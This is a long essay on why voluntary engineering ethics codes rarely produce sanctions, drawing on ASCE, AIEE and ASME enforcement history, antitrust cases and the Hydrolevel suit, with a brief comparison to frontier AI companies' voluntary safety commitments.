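# Why voluntary technical ethics codes rarely lead to sanctions, and what AI safety commitments can learn

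## How a breach of an ethics code becomes a sanction

An ethics code is a written set of duties that members of a profession or society agree to follow. In engineering, the first duty is usually to protect the health, safety and welfare of the public. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) adopted its first code in 1914, and most large engineering and computing societies now have one, including the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Under their rules, the societies can expel a member who breaks the code, but they have seldom done so over a danger to the public. This record has become relevant to AI because, since 2023, the companies that build the most capable models have published their own safety pledges, which at first had no law behind them.

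A breach of an ethics code has to pass through several steps before it leads to a penalty, and a case can fail at any of them. Somebody has to notice the breach, and somebody has to complain. The body that receives the complaint needs evidence and jurisdiction, meaning authority over that person and that kind of conduct. It then has to decide against the member and impose a penalty severe enough to matter to them.

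### What a society can take away, and what a licensing board can

A professional society is a private membership body, so it can expel a member but cannot take away the right to work. For engineering in the United States, that power belongs to licensing boards, public bodies that grant, suspend and revoke the legal right to practise. Every state has at least one, and the boards' national association, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), calls them "individual, autonomous regulatory agencies" in its *Model Rules* (2023).

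A sanction is a formal penalty for a breach, ranging from a private warning to expulsion, a fine or the loss of a licence. Which of these an engineer faces depends on who judges the case. Under ASCE's *Bylaws* (2023), a conduct case ends in exoneration, a letter of admonition, suspension or expulsion. Under Oklahoma's *Section 475.19*, the state's engineering board can also fine an engineer for each offence, restrict the engineer's work or revoke the licence.

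A member expelled from ASCE loses any committee seat, the privileges of membership and the right to put "M.ASCE" after their name. They also stop paying dues, which are $245 a year for an ordinary member aged 29 or over under ASCE's *Rules of Policy and Procedure* (2024). An expelled engineer with a valid state licence can keep working, because the legal right to do work that requires a licence depends on holding one and not on belonging to a society.

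The American Association of Neurological Surgeons suspended Donald Austin for six months over irresponsible expert testimony against a fellow member in a malpractice trial, and Austin sued. In *Austin v. American Association of Neurological Surgeons*, Judge Richard Posner (2001) noted that surgeons did not need to be members to practise neurosurgery and that Austin had continued to practise, but that his income from testifying had fallen from more than $220,000 a year to about $77,000. A society's penalty can therefore reduce a member's income when the member has relied on the society's name to earn it, as Austin had in front of a jury.

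Posner treated this as the loss of a sideline, which was too small to give Austin the right to sue over unfair procedure or bad faith. Illinois law gives that extra protection to members whose main livelihood is at stake. Austin could still have sued for defamation if the association had falsely attacked his competence. The more a society's membership is worth, the more its penalties deter, but the more readily a court will hear the member it punishes.

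### ASCE's procedure, from complaint to vote

Tara Hoke, ASCE's general counsel, described the society's enforcement process in 2008, and most of her account still holds. ASCE investigates only when someone reports a breach. In a 2011 column, Hoke traced this approach to ASCE's 1882 constitution, under which ten members could ask for another's removal, and to the belief that a disreputable member damaged the reputation of the rest. That belief is a reason to protect the members' honour, which has little to do with finding dangerous work.

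Anyone, member or not, may now file a complaint. ASCE's *Ethics Complaint Form* requires complainants to give their name, sign, and cite the provision of the code at issue. Signing may be the hardest part for an engineer reporting a colleague or a boss. The Bylaws also require members to report any violation they observe, but this duty has produced few reports. In 2011, when the society had about 144,000 members, Hoke put the average at ten complaints a year, half of which merited some discipline.

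The ratio alone cannot show how many breaches ASCE missed, because nobody knows how many there were. Hoke added that state boards may issue dozens of disciplinary actions a year, and that many cases involving ASCE members never reach its ethics committee. The committee considered monitoring court and licensing records itself but dropped the idea because ASCE had members in 154 countries, and the United States alone had 56 licensing jurisdictions. Twelve years later, Hoke (2023) called the dependence on complaints the most significant shortcoming of the process. ASCE has no right to referrals from licensing boards. It learned of one member's part in a corruption scandal about 20 years late, when an officer recognised a name on a mailing list.

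A complaint goes first to a staff member, who checks that it names a current ASCE member and cites the code. The Committee on Professional Conduct, made up of at least four former members of ASCE's governing Board of Direction, then decides whether the facts, if true, would amount to a violation. ASCE's membership grades are for individuals, so a complaint against a firm fails at this point. An accused member can try to resign before the verdict. If the Board accepts, the resignation is "with prejudice," which means the former member needs a two-thirds vote of the Executive Committee to return and the Board may publish the circumstances.

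The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has a narrower jurisdiction. Under its *Ethical Conduct Violation Procedures* (2019), ASME must receive a complaint within three years of the incident, or of when the complainant knew, or a member should have known, that it might be a violation. ASME also rejects employer-employee disputes that belong in legal or commercial channels. If an engineer is fired for objecting to an unsafe design, ASME could treat her complaint as such a dispute.

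Once ASCE's committee opens a case, it sends the accused member the charges and invites a reply. One committee member, a volunteer, interviews the parties and witnesses, reads court records and asks for anything else that might help, but cannot require anyone to provide it. Licensing boards can go further. *Arkansas Code* § 17-30-203, as published by FindLaw, lets the state's board subpoena witnesses and require people to produce books, papers and documents.

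Lawsuits also slow the process. ASCE's general policy is to take no action during a court case. CIHT (2026), a British institution for highway and transport professionals, also pauses its investigation until other proceedings end. It explains that those proceedings may supply a remedy or useful evidence, that a parallel inquiry might prejudice them, and that litigants might use the institution's process to extract evidence. These reasons are sensible, but they mean the professional verdict comes latest for failures serious enough to reach the courts, as fatal collapses often are. The delay can help a society that cannot compel testimony, since a court may have compelled it already.

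ASCE's rules direct the committee to try every alternative to a hearing first, including mediation, discussion and letters of concern. It may drop a case if the evidence is inconclusive. If it concludes that only formal discipline is appropriate, it sends the case to the Executive Committee and presents the evidence there. The accused member may bring a lawyer and witnesses. The Executive Committee votes by secret ballot, and a majority of those present can sustain the charge and impose any penalty short of expulsion. A member may skip the hearing by admitting the facts and accepting an agreed penalty.

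Only ASCE's full Board can expel a member. In 2008, a member facing expulsion had a hearing before the Executive Committee and another before the Board, and the final vote needed three-fourths of all Board members. The Committee on Professional Conduct now sends these cases straight to the Board, which can expel a member by a vote of three-fourths of those present if at least three-fourths of the Board attends, so a little over 56 percent of the whole Board can be enough. As of September 2025, ASCE's Structural Engineering Institute still held its members to the same code and the same committee's procedures (SEI, 2025).

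Few people may hear of a punishment even after a society votes to impose it. ASCE keeps its proceedings confidential and decides case by case whether to publish the outcome, name the member or tell a licensing board. ASME announces the disciplinary actions its governors take but withholds the member's name from the general membership.

### The expected penalty

What deters a would-be offender, as the economist George Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, put it, is the expected punishment. As a first approximation this is the probability of punishment times its size, so a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction counts as $100. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, points out that the probability is itself a product of conditional ones, such as the chance of arrest and then the chance of conviction given arrest. For a professional society, the steps from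 breach to sanction give:

E = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × L

Here E is the expected penalty, L is the loss that the sanction imposes, in money or its equivalent, and p₁ is the probability that someone notices the breach. The other probabilities are that someone who has noticed complains (p₂), that the society has jurisdiction (p₃), that it can get enough evidence (p₄) and that it then decides against the member (p₅). Each probability is conditional on all the steps before it. For example, p₄ is probably higher among complaints than among all breaches, because people who complain tend to hold some evidence.

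The probabilities in this table are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Step | Invented probability, given the steps before | Chance that a breach gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Someone complains | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| The society has jurisdiction | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| It can get the evidence | 0.6 | 0.096 |
| It decides against the member | 0.5 | 0.048 |

None of the five looks very unlikely on its own, but together they leave about a 1 in 21 chance of a sanction. If expulsion costs the member $10,000, also an invented figure, the expected penalty is $480. At the same odds, the expected penalty for losing a licence worth $500,000 to its holder would be $24,000.

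Whether $480 deters someone depends on how much they would gain from the breach. Stigler cites Gary Becker's formula for the expected utility of an offence, pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where Y is the gain, f the fine, p the overall probability of punishment, and U the value a person puts on a given sum of money. For someone who minds losing a dollar exactly as much as he enjoys gaining one, this reduces to Y − pf, so the breach is profitable whenever the gain exceeds the expected penalty. A smaller expected penalty is enough to deter someone who especially fears large losses.

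The formula covers a single breach. For n independent breaches, Stigler gives the chance of at least one conviction as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With the invented value of 0.048 for p, that chance is about 39 percent after ten breaches. The risk of conviction therefore accumulates for a habitual briber but not for an engineer who makes one bad decision about a dam.

In the formula, raising the chance of a complaint from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the expected penalty, and so does doubling the loss. Nagin's review of research on crime suggests that in practice the certainty of getting caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect. California's "three strikes" law was associated with arrest rates about 20 percent lower among people with two strikes, but its cost probably far exceeded its benefit. By contrast, in an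 experiment with people who had not paid court fines, the near-certain prospect of even a short jail term got them to pay.

Engineers differ greatly from the people in those studies, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to them. But one mechanism Nagin describes seems likely to apply to engineers too. People who are caught can lose the good opinion of friends and family and their social and economic standing, and these informal losses may far exceed the formal penalty. A professional society that keeps its findings confidential gives up much of that effect. It also has little room to raise L, since expulsion is the most it can do, so any large improvement has to come from the probabilities.

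### When the promise comes from a company

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, may make such promises in a safety framework. This is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The main difference from an ethics code is that a commitment binds a company rather than individuals. An ACM member is still bound by the code after changing employers, but a company's commitment stays with the company and need not make any one employee answerable.

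The same steps apply to a company's breach, but different people have to carry them out. An outside assessor, an organisation outside the company that examines its models or safety practices, may notice things the public cannot see. Under industry self-regulation, companies set rules and enforce them on one another, so a body exists to hear complaints. A government backstop is a public authority that can step in when private enforcement fails. A voluntary commitment alone comes with none of these. Even if people notice a breach and complain, p₃ can be close to zero because no body has clear authority to hear the case.

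## What civil engineers were expelled for, from 1899 to today

ASCE has had a body to hear complaints since at least 1878, when its constitution let the Board of Direction remove a member "for cause" after hearing his defence. A company's voluntary commitment may have no such body. ASCE's first recorded disciplinary action came in 1899, when it asked a member to resign, though Hoke (2008) does not say what he had done.

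He cannot have broken ASCE's ethics code, because the society did not have one yet. In 1877 its secretary, Gabriel Leverich, had proposed a resolution declaring it unprofessional for engineers to keep working for employers who overruled them on matters involving "serious risk to property and life." The board refused. ASCE's leaders regarded conduct as a matter of personal honour and believed no respectable engineer would put business ahead of the public's welfare, so they saw a rule as unnecessary or even insulting (Hoke 2007). For about 60 years after ASCE was founded in 1852, members kept rejecting proposals for a formal code (Pfatteicher, *Depending on Character*).

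They gave way in 1914, partly because medicine and law had codes and engineers wanted the same standing. Under the six articles of the first code, a member could not:

1. act for a client other than as a faithful agent, or take any pay beyond his stated charges;
2. falsely or maliciously injure another engineer's reputation or business;
3. try to supplant another engineer once a client had taken definite steps to hire him;
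4. cut his usual charges to underbid another engineer whose price he had learned;
5. review another engineer's work for the same client without his knowledge or consent, unless that engineer had left the job;
6. advertise in self-laudatory language.

The first article of the 1914 code protects clients, and the other five mostly protect engineers from one another. None of them mentions the public. Hoke (2014) concludes that an engineer who kept quiet about a client's illegal waste disposal because of a confidentiality agreement might have complied with the code. By the same analysis, an engineer who checked the design of a failing project at a state agency's request, without first telling the designer, would have broken it.

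### The San Gabriel Dam expulsions

ASCE later used the second article against two engineers, B. F. Jakobsen and James H. Payne, who had reported a waste of public money. The society's archives hold no records of the case, so Hoke relies largely on a pamphlet that Jakobsen published in 1955. Payne's name appears in the catalogue entry for Water Resources Collections & Archives' *Expulsion of B. F. Jakobsen and James H. Payne* (1936).

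In 1928 Los Angeles County signed a contract for a dam on the San Gabriel River. The chief engineer of the county's Flood Control District had chosen the site and supplied the design. The county agreed to pay $3 a cubic yard, more than the market rate, for excavation above the streambed and less than 40 cents for excavation below it. Several months into the work, a landslide sent 100,000 tons of earth into the pit. Engineers who studied the site reported that the rock was too unstable for a dam of that size, and the county abandoned the project after paying the contractor millions of dollars at the higher rate. An editorial in the *Los Angeles Times* alleged that the contractors had known the site was bad and had shifted their profit into the early digging.

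Another newspaper's editor asked Jakobsen to suggest an independent engineer, and Jakobsen named Payne. Payne found that the county had paid for nearly 800,000 cubic yards of excavation, although the district's engineer had reported 500,000. The contractor could charge only for excavation inside a line marked on the drawings, and more than 250,000 cubic yards lay outside it. At $3 a yard, 250,000 yards would cost $750,000, and Payne put the fraud at more than $700,000. Jakobsen checked the calculations and the editor published them.

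Someone then complained to the state licensing board that Payne had shown "gross incompetence." One witness sat on ASCE's Board of Direction and had written a commissioned report on the dam's failure that cleared the district's engineer. The licensing board looked at Payne's evidence and dismissed the charge. A few months later ASCE took up a complaint about the same findings. In January 1932 it expelled both men for "bringing on a brother engineer injury to his reputation."

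Their findings soon looked much more credible. Investigators discovered that a county supervisor had taken $80,000 in bribes from the dam's contractors. The Los Angeles Times' *Dam Scam Sent L.A. County Supervisor Up the River* (2002) identifies him as Sidney Graves. He collected the money the day after he persuaded the county board to pay the contractors $830,000 for equipment worth about an eighth of that. He went to prison for bribery. When the county prepared to sue over the excavation, the contractors quickly settled for $740,000. The county's new supervisors passed a resolution praising Jakobsen and Payne. Prominent members urged ASCE to rescind the expulsions, but over the next two decades its board refused.

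Jakobsen was not a neutral witness to his own expulsion, but the bribery conviction doesn't depend on his word. The settlement came very close to Payne's estimate, although a settlement does not prove fraud. Hoke doubts that ASCE would reach the same verdict now. She reads the second article, which covered false or malicious injury, as requiring bad faith and not just a mistake, and she found no reason to think the two men were insincere. The board had also ruled while legal action over the dam continued, possibly under the influence of a director with a personal interest in discrediting the report. In 1961 ASCE added a note to its professional guide confirming that members still had a moral obligation to expose unethical conduct to the proper authorities.

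### Punishing members for a lower price

The code's original fourth article had applied only to a member who knew a rival's price and cut his own to beat it. In November 1949 the Board of Direction banned members from bidding on price for any engineering work. ASCE argued that engineers who competed on price would skimp on quality, and that clients who chose on qualifications would get safer work. The Committee on Professional Conduct investigated a number of members under the new rule. Hoke reports that in one case, concluded in 1954, the society expelled or suspended about 14 members for bidding on price for a contract with South Carolina's highway department.

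A single contract therefore produced nearly three times as many sanctions as the roughly five a year that ASCE averaged around 2011. The most likely reason is that underbidding tends to get through the early steps between a breach and a sanction. A rival who loses a contract notices at once and has a financial motive to complain. The evidence is also easy to get, because the bid is a document with a price and a name on it. Hoke does not say who complained about the South Carolina bids, so the rivals' part in that case is an inference.

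The architects' records give firmer support. The American Institute of Architects (AIA) had a similar rule, Standard 9, against pursuing a commission after the client had chosen someone else. Between 1963 and 1977 the AIA handled 79 alleged violations and imposed sanctions in 28 of them (Sirica, 1979, *Mardirosian v. American Institute of Architects*). Only member architects and AIA chapters could file charges. In the Mardirosian case, the complainant was Seymour Auerbach, who had a contract to turn Washington's Union Station into a visitor centre. The government decided to replace him with Aram Mardirosian, who had been monitoring the project on its behalf, and Auerbach filed charges before his contract had formally ended. The government paid Auerbach about $700,000 for the work he had done, and the AIA suspended Mardirosian for a year.

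An unsafe design usually gives nobody a comparable reason to complain. No competitor loses a fee over it, and the flaw may be hidden in calculations that few people see, and those people tend to work for the firm or its client. Even a rival with a strong motive can fail if the breach left no written evidence. In the early 1980s the head of a small firm accused a politically connected ASCE member of getting officials to hold up a community college project until the architect considered him for the soil engineering work. The member denied it. The committee sought interviews with the architect and the state building authority but did not get them. It dismissed the case for lack of evidence, though it told the member that his account seemed "less than credible." Some five years later an independent commission reported that firms with political connections had won an inordinate number of the state's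 contracts. It cited the college project, where nearly $500,000 was spent on studies and planning for a campus that was never built. The commission did not mention the member directly, Hoke notes, so the accusation remains unproved.

### The antitrust cases

The price rule lasted until the federal government challenged it. In 1971 the U.S. Department of Justice ordered ASCE to hand over its documents on the ban, and soon signalled that it would sue under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. ASCE removed the express ban from its code around 19 October 1971, according to the department's *Complaint* (1972). The department sued anyway on 1 May 1972, alleging that ASCE and its roughly 64,000 members still had an understanding not to compete on price. ASCE also faced possible private lawsuits and chose to settle. The U.S. Department of Justice (1972)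 announced the suit and the proposed settlement on the same day.

ASCE's own columns differ on which agency it settled with. Hoke named the Justice Department in 2007 but the Federal Trade Commission in 2026. The decree supports the 2007 account. The *Final Judgment* of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York lists the United States as the plaintiff and gives the Attorney General and the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division the power to check compliance.

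ASCE admitted nothing under that decree, but it could no longer prohibit members from submitting price quotations "at any time" or call the practice unethical. It had 60 days to remove any such statement from its code, guides and bylaws. For five years it had to report annually on its compliance and state in every published copy of the code that quoting a price was not considered unethical. Justice Department officials could inspect its records and interview its staff on written request. No outside body had supervised ASCE's enforcement of safety duties this closely, because the code contained no such duties until 1976.

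In February 1975, less than three years after the decree took effect, ASCE broke it by suspending Franklin Sunn and George Tozer, the president and vice president of the engineering firm Metcalf & Eddy Limited, for three and two years respectively. The society had found them guilty of trying to supplant two other American firms that were negotiating to supervise a waterworks project in Bangkok. Hoke describes Metcalf & Eddy's offer as a late, unsolicited bid. But according to the judge's chronology, a Thai engineering company had approached their firm and asked for its rates, and Sunn had replied that he assumed the existing negotiations would end before any with his firm began. The Thai company told the government that the two American firms' proposal would cost 243 million baht and that it could save 57 million baht (about $2.7 million at the exchange rate in the court record). Bangkok's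 water authority then rejected the American firms' proposal as far too expensive.

ASCE argued that supplanting was a separate offence that the decree did not cover. In *United States v. American Soc. of Civil Engineers*, Cannella (1977) wrote that the two men had done nothing except quote a price, and held the society in contempt. He ordered ASCE to reinstate them, erase the proceedings from its records and publish a notice that their conduct had not been unethical. He declined to strike out the rule against supplanting altogether because he had seen only one misuse of it. ASCE's columns give two dates for the rule's removal, September 1976 and some time after Judge John Sirica found the architects' version unlawful in 1979. Cannella's order of August 1977 still treated the rule as one ASCE might enforce, so at least part of it probably remained after September 1976.

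The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) had a similar ban on competitive bidding and defended it up to the Supreme Court. It argued that price competition would lead to inferior engineering, which would endanger the public. The lower courts had refused to examine whether that was true, and in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) the Supreme Court agreed that they did not need to. Under the "rule of reason," a court asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and the ban plainly suppressed it. The court called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act," because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and a profession could not defend a ban by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

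This reasoning left much room for ethics codes. The court accepted that ethical norms may regulate and promote competition, and it let the NSPE seek permission for a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Societies could still expel members for dangerous work, but they lost a type of case that rivals were eager to report and committees could easily prove.

In the architects' case, Mardirosian sought triple damages not only from the AIA but also from Auerbach, who had filed the charges. The ruling concerned only the supplanting rule, but the prospect of such a suit might deter a competitor from complaining about anything, including a real danger.

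### Public safety enters the code

ASCE rewrote its code while these cases were under way. Its committees had noticed that the code did not mention the public welfare, which they considered an engineer's primary concern. The Justice Department was threatening further action over three other articles, and a kickback scandal had forced Vice President Spiro Agnew to resign and embarrassed the engineers who paid him. On 25 September 1976, the board approved a new code whose first duty was to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" (Hoke 2011).

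In April 1976 the Committee on Professional Conduct, which would have to enforce the new code, told the board that the draft was ambiguous and "difficult to enforce," and that the new canons would have kept it from investigating some of its current and past cases. It was especially scornful of a canon requiring engineers to associate only with reputable people. The board replaced that canon with a general duty to uphold the profession's honour but otherwise set the warnings about enforcement aside. The committee may have been defending familiar rules. Still, it may take an engineering investigation to prove that a member failed to hold safety paramount, and only one document to prove that he underbid a rival.

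### Bribery and bid-rigging, after the prosecutors

The same committee may have been busier in the mid-1970s than at any time since. Over three years in that period, ASCE disciplined more than 40 members for fraud, bribery or similar offences, according to Hoke (2019). Nearly a dozen of them had taken part in the kickback scheme in Baltimore County, Maryland, where Agnew had once been county executive. Engineers there paid officials a share of their fees in return for public contracts.

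More than 100 ASCE members signed a petition demanding action. The evidence was already public, since prosecutors had given several engineers immunity in exchange for testimony. One of them, the head of a small firm, declined on his lawyers' advice to tell ASCE anything beyond the public record. The committee relied on trial transcripts and news coverage, and the board expelled him (Hoke, 2018). Savino and Smith (2005) count four expulsions over the payments to Agnew, and a five-year suspension for a member who had contributed 20 percent of his firm's payments to another county executive. Several engineers who had testified also lost their licences, despite their immunity from prosecution.

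The engineers claimed that only large or highly specialised firms could afford to refuse to pay. William Kahl and William Neale refused, and their firms still won public contracts, but less often. A local newspaper found that officials in neighbouring Anne Arundel County had passed over Kahl's firm for four contracts and Neale's for five in two years. All nine contracts went to firms that had allegedly paid.

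The committee had many corruption cases to deal with, but it also took up the case of a county engineer who had been rude to an 11-year-old girl. She had written to ask him to repair a small bridge instead of replacing it. He called the residents of her village "moochers and parasites" and criticised her spelling. After a committee member read about it in the press, the committee sent the engineer an informal letter of censure. Hoke's account of that period also mentions academic misconduct and employment disputes, but no unsafe structures.

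In the later bribery and bid-rigging cases that ASCE has described, the courts had usually done most of the work:

- A member who rigged bids for U.S. Army Corps of Engineers projects pleaded guilty and testified against the others. He accepted a two-year suspension from ASCE, Hoke (2006) reports.
- The president of a paving firm pleaded guilty to a bid-rigging conspiracy and served 60 days in prison. Hoke says he accepted a three-year suspension, after arguing that such bids were a professional courtesy.
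- A federal court convicted a local official of taking bribes from an engineering firm. ASCE expelled him, according to Hoke.
- The committee recommended expelling three members over rigged bids for dredging along the Gulf Coast. All three gave up their memberships before the hearing, Hoke writes.
- A city's wastewater director received 18 months in prison for steering work to a firm in exchange for campaign contributions. He too resigned from ASCE first, according to Savino and Smith.

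ASCE published a notice in each of these five cases without giving names. Yet it had named Sunn and Tozer in its magazine in March 1975 for quoting a price. The bribed official's case also fell under the old code, so a change in the rules cannot easily explain the difference. The penalties for bid-rigging were also uneven, ranging from a two-year suspension to a recommendation of expulsion, although cooperation with prosecutors may account for part of that.

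ASCE's staff chose the cases in these columns to teach lessons, so they can't be used to judge how common each offence was. ASCE does not appear to publish annual case counts. The nearest substitutes are the figure of more than 40 members disciplined in three years and the 2011 average of about five a year. Membership more than doubled between 1972 and 2011, so the annual rate fell from about 21 disciplined members per 100,000 to about 3.5. The first figure covers only financial offences and comes from a period of exceptional scandals, so the drop may reflect a change in what prosecutors did more than a change in what ASCE did.

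Other bodies did handle safety cases. After walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in 1981, for example, a state licensing board imposed the heaviest professional penalties.

In 2023, Hoke drew on the case of the member whose corruption ASCE discovered some 20 years late to warn that without a report "no investigation is ever likely to occur." The member had made several thousand dollars in illegal campaign payments to a county commissioner, who helped steer a multimillion-dollar transport project to the member's firm, and he had pleaded guilty in open court. When ASCE wrote to him, he did not deny what he had done. The committee found that he had clearly violated the code but took no formal action, because the case was so old and he had retired more than 15 years earlier. Hoke adds that committee members have often brought in cases they saw in the news themselves. They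 may learn of a member's conviction this way, but they are very unlikely to learn of a dangerous design that has not yet failed.

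## Industry money and industry volunteers in engineering societies, 1912 to 2009

An engineering society that rarely hears about dangerous work may also have reasons not to look for it. The companies and public agencies that employ its members can influence it. Their staff pay dues and vote, and their executives may join and sit on the board. Employers can also let staff spend working hours on the society's committees, pay the society for studies, or sponsor its events. A voting majority can rewrite the ethics code or choose who enforces it. A single volunteer on a technical committee may be able to change one ruling without anyone else in the society noticing.

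### Utility executives in the electrical engineers' institute

The American Institute of Electrical Engineers (AIEE), founded in 1884, was one of the two societies that merged in 1963 to form the IEEE. Businesses, mostly electric utilities, employed the great majority of the AIEE's early members. Joseph Herkert, in *Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers*, draws on Edwin Layton's history *The Revolt of the Engineers* to describe how business interests came to dominate the institute by the late 1920s. The institute lowered its membership standards, which let in utility executives. It also confined local sections to technical subjects, censored publications that criticised business practices, replaced open elections with a nominating committee, and used its ethics code to restrict public discussion of the profession.

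Under the AIEE's 1912 code, an engineer's "first professional obligation" was to protect the interests of clients or employers. An engineer who kept quiet about a dangerous substation because his employer told him to was arguably following the code. In a case like that, business influence takes effect before any sanctioning process can begin, because there is no breach to report.

Walter Elden, a retired engineer who has campaigned for the IEEE to support members in ethical disputes, dates the change earlier. In *IEEE'S ENGINEERS AND TECHNOLOGISTS NEED THEIR OWN PROFESSIONAL SOCIETY*, he traces it to a 1912 decision of the New York Supreme Court that let business members serve on the AIEE's board. Elden is an advocate, but he and Herkert both describe a takeover through membership and votes. Neither suggests that the utilities needed to give the institute money.

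Business influence explains the AIEE's treatment of dissent better than it explains why the society's early code lacked a duty to the public. In 1912 ASME proposed a joint code to the civil and electrical engineers. The plan failed because of differences between the disciplines and in their relationships to business, according to the encyclopedia article *Engineering Ethics*, but the codes the societies then wrote separately had much in common. ASCE wrote most of its 1914 code for engineers who competed for clients, and it also left out a duty to the public. The AIEE revised its code in 1950 to require "due regard for the safety of life and health of the public," 26 years before ASCE added public safety to its own. If utility executives were the main obstacle to a safety duty, the AIEE should have been slower than ASCE to adopt one.

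ASME had its own dispute over dissent in the 1970s. A group of members led by Victor Paschkis, an emeritus professor at Columbia, had organised in 1968 to get engineers to confront the harm done by technology, and by 1972 it had become ASME's technology and society division. At an ASME ethics conference in Baltimore, speakers described engineers who had objected to hazards in a California transit system, a fighter plane's brakes and a nuclear plant's welds, and named the companies. In *ASME Engineers Facing Off*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader openly sided with the division and reported that ASME's leadership had tried to abolish it the year before and was now trying to downgrade it. He also repeated a charge by one member, Adolph Ackerman, that ASME had sacrificed safety in its boiler code to the nuclear industry. He gave no evidence for the charge, but a manufacturer had by then used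 the same code against a competitor.

### ASME v. Hydrolevel

The boiler code is a technical standard, separate from ASME's ethics code. By 1982, 46 states had adopted it, so a product that did not meet it was hard to sell. A boiler that runs dry can explode, so the code required every heating boiler to have a low-water fuel cutoff, which stops the fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. A newer company, Hydrolevel, sold one with a short time delay, so that surging and bubbling water would not shut the boiler off needlessly. In early 1971, Brooklyn Union Gas, which had bought from McDonnell & Miller for several years, switched to Hydrolevel.

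The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) and a teaching case, Texas A&M University's *ASME vs. Hydrolevel Corp* (1995), give the sequence:

1. In April 1971 two McDonnell & Miller vice presidents, Eugene Mitchell and John James, had dinner in Chicago with T. R. Hardin, an executive at a boiler insurance company. Hardin chaired the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the boiler code, and James was its vice chairman.
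2. James and Hardin drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. They wrote it to draw a negative answer and sent it under Mitchell's name, without mentioning Hydrolevel.
3. An ASME employee, Bradford Hoyt, followed the usual routine and passed the letter to the subcommittee's chairman, who was Hardin. By treating his reply as "unofficial," Hardin could write it without consulting the other members.
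4. Hoyt signed the reply without checking it and sent it on ASME stationery. It warned that a time delay left "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level.
5. McDonnell & Miller told its salesmen to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device did not meet the code.

The engineering in Hardin's reply was also poor. As the Court of Appeals pointed out, a cutoff mounted high enough could allow for the delay and still stop the fuel in time. A former customer told Hydrolevel about the reply, and the company demanded a correction in March 1972. James had become the subcommittee's chairman by May. ASME answered in June that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it added a warning that James had suggested, and customers continued to resist the product.

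In 1974, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported on Hydrolevel's difficulties, ASME's Professional Practice Committee investigated and concluded that all the society's officials had acted properly. It never discovered that James had helped write the original question. His role became public only when he testified before a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. Hydrolevel sued a few months later. Before the trial, it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

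In November 1973 a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James because of his "skill in influencing the various code making bodies to 'legislate' in favor" of the company's products. The executive called this a planned strategy and cited the company's market share of more than 70 percent as evidence that it worked. The company did not have to pay ASME for this influence. It employed James, and ASME relied on industry volunteers for much of its work.

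McDonnell & Miller settled with Hydrolevel for $725,000, and Hardin's employer settled for $75,000. ASME went to trial, partly because its officials feared that a settlement would encourage nuisance suits. The jury set the damages at $3.3 million. The judge subtracted the $800,000 in settlements and tripled the rest, as antitrust law provides, for a total of $7.5 million. ASME's annual operating budget was a little over $12 million.

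The Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability by six votes to three. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, relied on "apparent authority," the principle that an organisation is liable for the acts of people who reasonably appear to speak for it. ASME had argued that it should be liable only if it had approved what its volunteers did. Blackmun replied that a society could then protect itself by staying ignorant, which would encourage it to supervise its volunteers as little as possible.

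Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, objected that the scheme had benefited the manufacturer but not ASME. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and he thought the ruling might lead it to stop answering them. Several organisations, including the IEEE, had urged the court to side with ASME.

Powell also believed that a voluntary association had no adequate way to protect itself from such liability. ASME's later reforms are evidence against this view. It began to require at least five people, instead of two, to review each interpretation, to publish its interpretations, and to have staff and committee volunteers sign conflict-of-interest pledges. The damages also fell after the Court of Appeals found the award excessive. A second jury set them at $1.1 million, which was tripled to $3.3 million. The parties claimed more than $4 million in lawyers' fees, and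 the case settled for $4.75 million.

Hydrolevel is strong evidence that a company could steer a society's technical rulings, but weaker evidence about discipline. The Professional Practice Committee may have been lenient with colleagues, or it may have cleared them in good faith because it did not know the most important fact and could not compel anyone to disclose it.

### ASCE's review of the New Orleans levee failures

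Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans on 29 August 2005, and levees and floodwalls designed by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers failed. The Corps set up the Interagency Performance Evaluation Task Force to investigate and paid ASCE $1.1 million to review the task force's work, much as companies pay their own auditors. ASCE had worked under a similar arrangement before, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency paid it about $257,000 to investigate the collapse of the World Trade Center, according to an Associated Press story carried by Fox News. That team included the wife of the towers' structural engineer and a member of the original design team. Its leader, Gene Corley, defended the choice, saying such people had information that was hard to get any other way.

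ASCE did criticise the Corps. In March 2006, while the review was under way, it publicly warned the head of the Corps about defects in the levee designs that it said required his "immediate attention," the Los Angeles Times reported in *Engineers Want Levees in New Orleans to Be Checked*. ASCE's 2007 report blamed the failures on poor design and the Corps' use of incorrect engineering data.

The worst of the dispute was over the report's press release of 1 June 2007, which suggested that much of the death and destruction would have happened even if the floodwalls had held. Other scientific organisations had criticised the Corps much more harshly, according to a newspaper article quoted in the blog post *Drove My Chevy to the Levee but the Levee was Gone* (2007).

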